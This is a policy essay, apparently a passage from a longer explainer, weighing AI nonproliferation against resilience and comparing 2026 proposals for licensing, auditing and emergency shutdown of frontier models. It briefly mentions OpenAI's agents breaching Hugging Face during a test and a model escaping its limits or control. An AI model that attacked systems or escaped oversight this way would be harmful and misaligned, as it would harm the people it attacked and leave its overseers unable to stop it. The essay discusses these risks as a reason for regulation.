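The more of these three marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan consider American chip controls fairly modest. They also have little objection to voluntary tests before a model's release, which could give defenders more time. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 seems to have all three. It was based on anticipated harm, it restricted Anthropic instead of any attacker, and it came in a private letter without a hearing.

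Kapoor and Narayanan worry that a nonproliferation policy would have to keep expanding. If governments restricted closed models, people would switch to open ones. Governments would then have to restrict those too, and perhaps approve every new release or limit where researchers could travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strong controls to say in advance where they would stop, which is a fair demand. Hendrycks and colleagues have partly met it by rejecting licences for models and proposing to ban the release of weights only for models above a stated level of skill in virology.

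Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the history of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The US government feared that criminals and foreign powers would use it to hide from investigators. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that products include a secret way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing such software. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts to show how absurd it was to treat a few lines of text as a weapon. Court rulings and policy changes eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

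The failure of controls on encryption software is good evidence that governments struggle to contain software once ordinary computers can run it, but weaker evidence that they shouldn't try with AI. Encryption mostly protects its users, so the failure did little damage and a great deal of good. It would have been a disaster if the software had been better at breaking into banks than at protecting them, and a capable AI model can do both.

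Kapoor and Narayanan see cybersecurity as a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws faster than a person can. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge amounts of unexpected input until something breaks. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. The change was still painful; in the early days of the internet, a 15-year-old could knock major shopping sites offline.

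Open models have already helped a defender in much the same way. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled engineers. A critic quoted in the article argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

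A clear advantage of resilience is that it works no matter where the attacker got the model. In an earlier example, ten would-be mass killers each had a 5% chance of success, so there was about a 40% chance that at least one would succeed. If better defences cut each attacker's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance would fall to about 5%. Limiting the model to a small group of users would, in theory, cut the risk further, to 0.05%, but one published copy would undo that reduction.

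Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way the United States makes policy for governments' failure to fund resilience. Resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, companies and local governments, and any of them can hold it up, whereas a president can restrict an AI company almost alone. They may be right about the cause, but it also weakens their proposal, because resilience would have to wait until government improves.

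### What resilience may not stop

There may be no adequate defence against some attacks, such as a virus that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms. Toner concedes that the adaptations may be too difficult, or the buffer for making them too short, and that she would be pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

For biological weapons, however, defenders can also control the materials an attacker needs. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track access to dangerous materials. These measures are a form of nonproliferation, like the rules for the ingredients of chemical weapons. An attacker can download the genetic sequence of a virus but not the virus itself. The nuclear comparison therefore works better for laboratory supplies than for AI models, at least until machines that make DNA become cheap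 and common. Defenders against cyberattacks have no comparable materials to control, because the attacker needs only a computer.

Delay can also be useful even if control eventually fails, provided that governments use it to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan write that nonproliferation may delay the spread of dangerous models by only a few months, but that is partly because companies now publish weights so freely. If governments grew complacent during a longer delay, they would do little more than postpone a disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan fear this outcome, particularly if a technical advance suddenly made dangerous models cheap.

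Toner says her objection does not apply to controls aimed at frontier AI. Chip controls can't stop someone from setting up eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who builds a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them. She is doubtful about using controls built into chips against terrorists, but thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement about the most advanced AI.

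She also leaves out the danger that people lose control of AI itself. Societies have a lot of experience with criminals who get more powerful tools, but none with machines more capable than people. If an AI escaped control, people might not get the chance to adapt. Such a system would presumably appear first among the most advanced models, so limits on the largest training runs could delay it.

But a policy that targets the frontier can end up having to target a fixed level of capability. If some level of AI is too dangerous for anyone to build, it will still be too dangerous when a small company can afford to build it, and the cost will probably fall as it does for other capabilities. Limits on the frontier would then give researchers time to learn how to control such systems before governments faced Toner's problem again. MIRI accepts this and proposes policing research as well as chips.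 People who find policing research intolerable have to hope that safety research succeeds in the time available.

### What the two camps agree on

The two sides are closer than their argument over the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan all accept that AI misuse could do serious harm and that present defences are inadequate. Nobody in this debate thinks a frontier developer should publish its most dangerous model as soon as it is trained. Toner says that nonproliferation's controls on chips, weights and access might each have a place in a wider strategy, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

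Toner adds that when she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want roughly what she wants: a delay of a year or two before open release, better protection against Chinese theft, and time for defenders to prepare. She says some are at least as worried about losing control of AI as they are about terrorism, but think terrorism sounds more respectable. She believes this damages their credibility, because listeners hear and judge their proposal as a call for permanent and intrusive controls against misuse.

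They still disagree about what to do if the buffer runs out before defences are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills off the internet indefinitely. Toner would concentrate on preparing for such a model's release, since she expects that someone will eventually be able to build one cheaply. Governments have hardly begun to face the choice. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models doesn't cover open-weight ones.

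## How can public limits work while AI stays in private hands?

A government can limit what a private AI company does without owning any part of it. It can require the company to publish what it knows about a model, hire outside auditors, withdraw the model when ordered, or get permission before releasing or even training it. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed all of these measures, but Congress had passed none. Officials were already approving some releases, although no law required their approval.

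### How Washington reviews models now

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new AI models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that a developer may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licences or permits.

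In practice the government had more say than that. In June it forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and had OpenAI limit its launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, whose names OpenAI shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress says this formalised government approval of frontier models, which seems too strong because no law set out what OpenAI had to prove. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government force a rival to switch off a model.

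The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that missed the deadline would not break any law, but it might reasonably worry about the consequences for its next launch.

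### Disclosure and audits

Suppose a company called Northway has trained a model called Heron using 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the past three years Northway has taken in $8 billion and spent $15 billion on developing AI. Its tests suggest that Heron could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, so it has added a filter that blocks 96% of requests for such help. Northway's staff will start using Heron in January, and the company wants to sell it from 1 March.

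Disclosure is the lightest of the proposed rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make Northway publish a report on Heron by launch day. The report would cover Heron's intended uses, its restrictions, and the results of tests for catastrophic risk. Northway could black out trade secrets and security details if it explained why and sent officials the full text. It would also have to publish its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and tell the government every three months about risks from its internal use of AI. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

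Under disclosure rules, Northway would still decide whether to release Heron, using evidence it had gathered itself. It could honestly report that Heron was dangerous and release it anyway without breaking the rules. Disclosure therefore works only if somebody else, such as an insurer, a customer or a regulator with more power, acts on the report. California's SB 53 already relies on disclosure, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*.

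A compliance audit goes further by checking whether Northway follows its own rules. Illinois will require one every year from 2028 under SB 315. But if Northway's rules call for a filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests, Heron passes by blocking 96%, even though one dangerous request in 25 still gets through.

The FRONTIER Act would therefore also have outsiders judge whether the rules are good enough. This requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, including Northway. Northway would hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to Northway and the government at least every six months.

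The verifier would ask whether Heron's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron brings benefits of $20 billion a year and adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so Heron passes. If the chance were 0.3%, the expected harm would be $30 billion and Heron would fail. Nobody can yet tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.3% risk, so the decision would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement. Friedman would probably approve of weighing consequences, but a follower of Nozick would object that the people at risk never agreed to the exchange.

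The verifier could recommend fixes but could not stop the launch. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer Heron to the Secretary of Commerce.

California recently enacted SB 813, its own framework for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to fast-track both.

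### Orders to stop

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, sale or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the procedure. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. If the Secretary issued a provisional order against Heron on 1 March and a final order when the first expired, Heron could stay off the market until mid-July.

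Northway could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Anthropic got no such hearing over Fable 5. Defying the order could cost Northway $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

The bill defines "imminent" broadly. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. An official could argue that Heron's leaky filter already meets that definition. Northway would reply that nobody is about to make a virus, and a court would have to decide.

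A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in that breach. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

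The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican have published as a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test Heron before Northway used it internally in January and again before its March launch. The model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the three main frontier bills but criticise its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, people could download models as capable as the closed models available when the bill passed about a year before the new tests began.

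The European Union can already block models. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, demand fixes, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules would cover Heron if Northway offered it in the EU, even if Northway had no office there.

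### Permission before release or training

The MONITOR Act, a bill by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require Northway to get a licence before it released Heron. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. The main difference from an emergency order is that the bill would bar Northway from selling Heron even if officials did nothing.

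The American AI Security Act, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, falls between the two. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Northway would have to submit Heron by the end of December to be sure of launching on 1 March.

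This makes staffing important. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of a similar framework that a test with a deadline is only as binding as the evaluator's capacity to carry it out. If five developers each released six models a year and every review took 30 days, the evaluator would be reviewing two or three models at a time. With too few staff, a rule with a deadline would let untested models through, and a licensing rule would delay safe ones.

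A licence for release also comes too late for some dangers. By March, Northway's staff would have been using Heron for two months, and in that time a thief could have copied the weights or the model could have escaped its limits. Some proposals therefore apply before release. The SAFE draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much the company puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to banning fully automated AI research.

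On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human abilities is a low bar for superintelligence,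 and a court might apply it to systems that companies already sell.

Sanders and Casar's summary gives no computing threshold for the pause, so it doesn't show which companies would have to stop. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons, although that crime carries a minimum sentence of 25 years. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

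The earlier the government steps in, the less the company loses by stopping, but the less anyone knows about the model. Before training, there is no model to test, so officials would have to rely on the planned computing power, the results of earlier models and the company's security. These are good evidence of whether a company can protect its weights, but much weaker evidence of whether Heron will be able to help someone make a virus.

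### The main measures compared

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop Heron | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December | Nobody | None |
| California SB 53 and SB 813 | Enacted | Nobody | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | Breach of the act, or serious systemic risk |
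| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No licence for release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | New federal agency | Superintelligence, or development during the pause |

None of the American proposals is close to becoming law. In September President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules because existing powers were adequate, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the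 Senate if every member voted.

California may act first. In November Newsom published proposals that would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build better AI. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin calls them much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. He argues that companies couldn't move all their researchers out of the state within months, and that the rules could also cover companies elsewhere that do business in California. He worries most about a court challenge. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but Trahan's revised version would let stricter state laws stand.

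### Open-weight and foreign models

These rules work best on closed models. If Northway published Heron's weights, an order from the Secretary of Commerce would come too late to recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act counts publishing weights as a change big enough to require a new report, but the report may appear on the same day as the weights. A licence or a test before release would be more useful because officials could still prevent publication.

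The Kill Switch Act would miss most free models because an operator that offers a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

On paper, the FRONTIER Act covers any developer operating in American commerce, including foreign ones. The government could fine a Chinese company with American assets, but it could do little about one that only posted its weights online from Beijing. Gottheimer's second bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal devices. That might protect the government from a compromised model, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from downloading a Chinese model.

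Competition from foreign models also makes it harder to decide what counts as dangerous. Anthropic defended Fable in June by showing that a Chinese model could write the same attack code. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is not responsible for information that people can get from a source other than an AI model. The same definition covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that a free Chinese model makes it available. Congress should settle this. Officials who ignore foreign models may ban Americans from selling what anyone can download, but accepting every published model as an excuse would let developers release anything that the most careless developer in the world has already released.

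### Speech, research and small companies

American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government had violated free speech by requiring the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Northway could make a similar argument about Heron's weights. The government would reply that the weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for ideas, unlike a program, which people can read to learn how it works. No court has settled whether requiring a licence to publish weights violates free speech.

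The objection is weaker if Northway only sells access to Heron, because selling access looks more like running a service than publishing. Free-speech law may therefore protect developers most when they publish weights, which is also when a late decision does the most damage.

A licensing system can survive this objection if it has strict limits. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before cinemas showed them. It held that the censor must carry the burden of proof, decide quickly, and get a prompt ruling from a court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to meeting these requirements, because they have time limits, place the burden on the Secretary, and are subject to court review. A licensing system with no deadline would be much harder to defend, because officials could withhold a licence by not deciding.

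High thresholds protect most researchers, because 10^26 operations is far beyond what a university laboratory can run. They also address the complaint that big companies like regulation because small competitors can't afford to comply. If audits and compliance staff cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 40% for one that earns $50 million. The FRONTIER Act requires outside verifiers only for its top tier, which covers roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

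A fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models as training gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act would allow officials to raise its thresholds but not to lower them. Even an emergency order couldn't cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, because the act wouldn't count it as a frontier model. Congress could fix this by letting officials add models that show a specified dangerous ability, although smaller developers would then need cheap tests to find out whether the law applied to them.

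### Who checks the checkers?

Critics doubt that civil servants can judge technology that companies barely understand. One essay states the complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Supporters of private verifiers see them as a solution. An article for the Foundation for American Innovation argues that verifiers would compete for customers, build a track record, and lose their licences if their work was biased or shoddy. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, in the Washington Examiner, adds that the government can't just pay CAISI to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet.

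However, a company choosing its own verifier may prefer a lenient one to a rigorous one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this through checks on who funds each verifier and the loss of a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. But revoking a licence after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent that catastrophe.

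Gottheimer argues that private testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government team could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers to assess. Government review seems better for biological weapons, where much of the evidence is secret. Private firms could still check routine matters, such as whether a company followed its own procedures.

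A company can also capture the law itself. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim complains that Anthropic wanted light rules to head off heavier ones, whereas the usual theory of capture is that large companies want heavy rules to keep out small rivals. Amodei's outline six weeks later did include government power to block unsafe models, which is at least a stronger public position.

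### Could a licence become a political weapon?

The events of 2026 make this a serious objection. A federal judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. An administration with licensing powers could retaliate less publicly, by delaying a critic's model while approving a rival's. In an industry where the lead can change within weeks, a slow review could do a lot of damage. Officials could also approve a dangerous model from a company they liked.

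Clear criteria, written reasons and appeals make such abuse harder to hide. But judges tend to defer to officials on national security, and appeals under the FRONTIER Act would go to the D.C. Circuit, the court that upheld one of the designations against Anthropic. The bill's July version has the Secretary of Commerce appoint the official who licenses the verifiers, so that official would have little independence from the president. A commission whose members the president could not easily dismiss would be safer, though the Supreme Court has become less willing to uphold such protections.

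Reuters reported in September that senators were discussing a role for the federal courts when the government wants to block a model. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would protect companies better than allowing an appeal afterwards. Congress could let officials block a model on their own for a few days in an emergency, then require a judge's approval to continue the block.

The present informal system is also open to abuse. Officials can ask for a delay without publishing a reason, and a company that depends on their goodwill will probably agree. A law with deadlines and a right of appeal could leave developers freer than they are now, if it also stopped officials from using other powers for the same purpose. The FRONTIER Act attempts this by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official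 could still restrict a model by giving a different reason, such as controlling exports.

### What each side could accept

Many libertarians could accept disclosure because it helps customers and insurers protect themselves, although some would object to the government compelling it. Nozick's followers could also accept an emergency order based on evidence about a particular model, though they would probably want the government to compensate anyone it left badly off. They would find a general licence hard to accept because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Requiring permission before training would be even harder to accept, because there is no model yet that could be shown to be dangerous. Rothbard's followers would reject every state-enforced measure here and might prefer verifiers that companies hire voluntarily.

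People who want the state to have the final say could accept private ownership if officials could inspect every frontier model and stop it quickly. They would find the White House Accord far too weak. A licence that covered only release would also be inadequate, because a company strong enough to threaten the state could use its best model without releasing it. The SAFE draft would suit them better, because its evaluators would see models before staff used them. Ackerman would still object, because the owners would keep their companies and the profits.

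The narrowest agreement might be on emergency orders that cover internal use and need a judge's approval within days. Such orders could stop Northway from selling Heron, but they wouldn't meet the state's demand that Northway supply it to the army and give up its limits on how soldiers use it. Noah Smith and Ben Thompson think the state will eventually insist on this, while most libertarians would consider it conscription.
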